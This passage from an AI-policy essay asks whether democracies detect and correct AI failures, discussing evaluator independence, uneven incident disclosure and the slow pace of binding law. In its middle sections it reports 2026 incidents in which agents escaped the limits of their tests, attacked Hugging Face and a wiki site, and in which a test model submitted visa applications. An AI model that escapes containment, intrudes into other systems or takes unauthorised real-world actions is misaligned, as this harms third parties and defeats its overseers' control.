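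The leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators shortly before the letter appeared on 18 September, so the principle has powerful supporters. Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from the extra work. Others, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, are academics. The accord that followed 11 days later adopted the idea of an independent outsider but did not define independence.

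The field is also small enough for people to move easily between its sides. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that these moves affected what they wrote. But the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommended would be hard to impose where so few people have the necessary skills.

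### Do democracies correct their failures?

Defenders of democracy can concede all this and reply that free countries at least find out about their failures and can then act on them. Events in the summer of 2026 give good support to the first claim. Within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed that agents had escaped the limits of their tests, as LawAI (2026) observed when it announced a public discussion of the incidents. No Chinese developer published anything comparable. Chinese companies may have had fewer incidents, but nobody outside them can tell.

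Disclosure was still uneven. The public first learned of the attacks on Hugging Face and a German wiki site from outsiders, not from OpenAI. Public disclosure worked best when a victim or a rival investigator had the means to speak first.

The second half of the reply is weaker because most corrections so far have been voluntary. The accord's clause on models that hack into other systems followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Both responses came within about ten weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, much faster than legislation usually passes, but OpenAI is free to decide differently about its next model.

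The task force has so far relied on warnings. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Its leaders then told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), but it did commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

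None of the binding rules in the table was a response to the Hugging Face attack. The European Union adopted its Act in 2024, California and New York passed their laws in 2025, and Illinois's legislature approved its bill in May 2026. The governor of Illinois signed it in July, about ten days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. These laws show that democracies can act before a disaster, but also that they take a long time to do so. Illinois will not require its first audits until about 18 months after the attack, whereas two weeks passed between OpenAI noticing its agents' message board and an attack on another company.

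Reforms made after a scandal can also be too narrow. Japan's reforms of 2002 to 2004, for example, left Fukushima exposed to a tsunami. The accord is broader because it also covers biological and chemical threats, but all its controls depend on standards that the companies have not yet written.

State law could make some of these promises binding sooner. If a company wrote its audit commitment into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for breaking that commitment. But SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics could object to the change, as they did when four companies weakened their pledges to pause, but they could not make the company reverse it.
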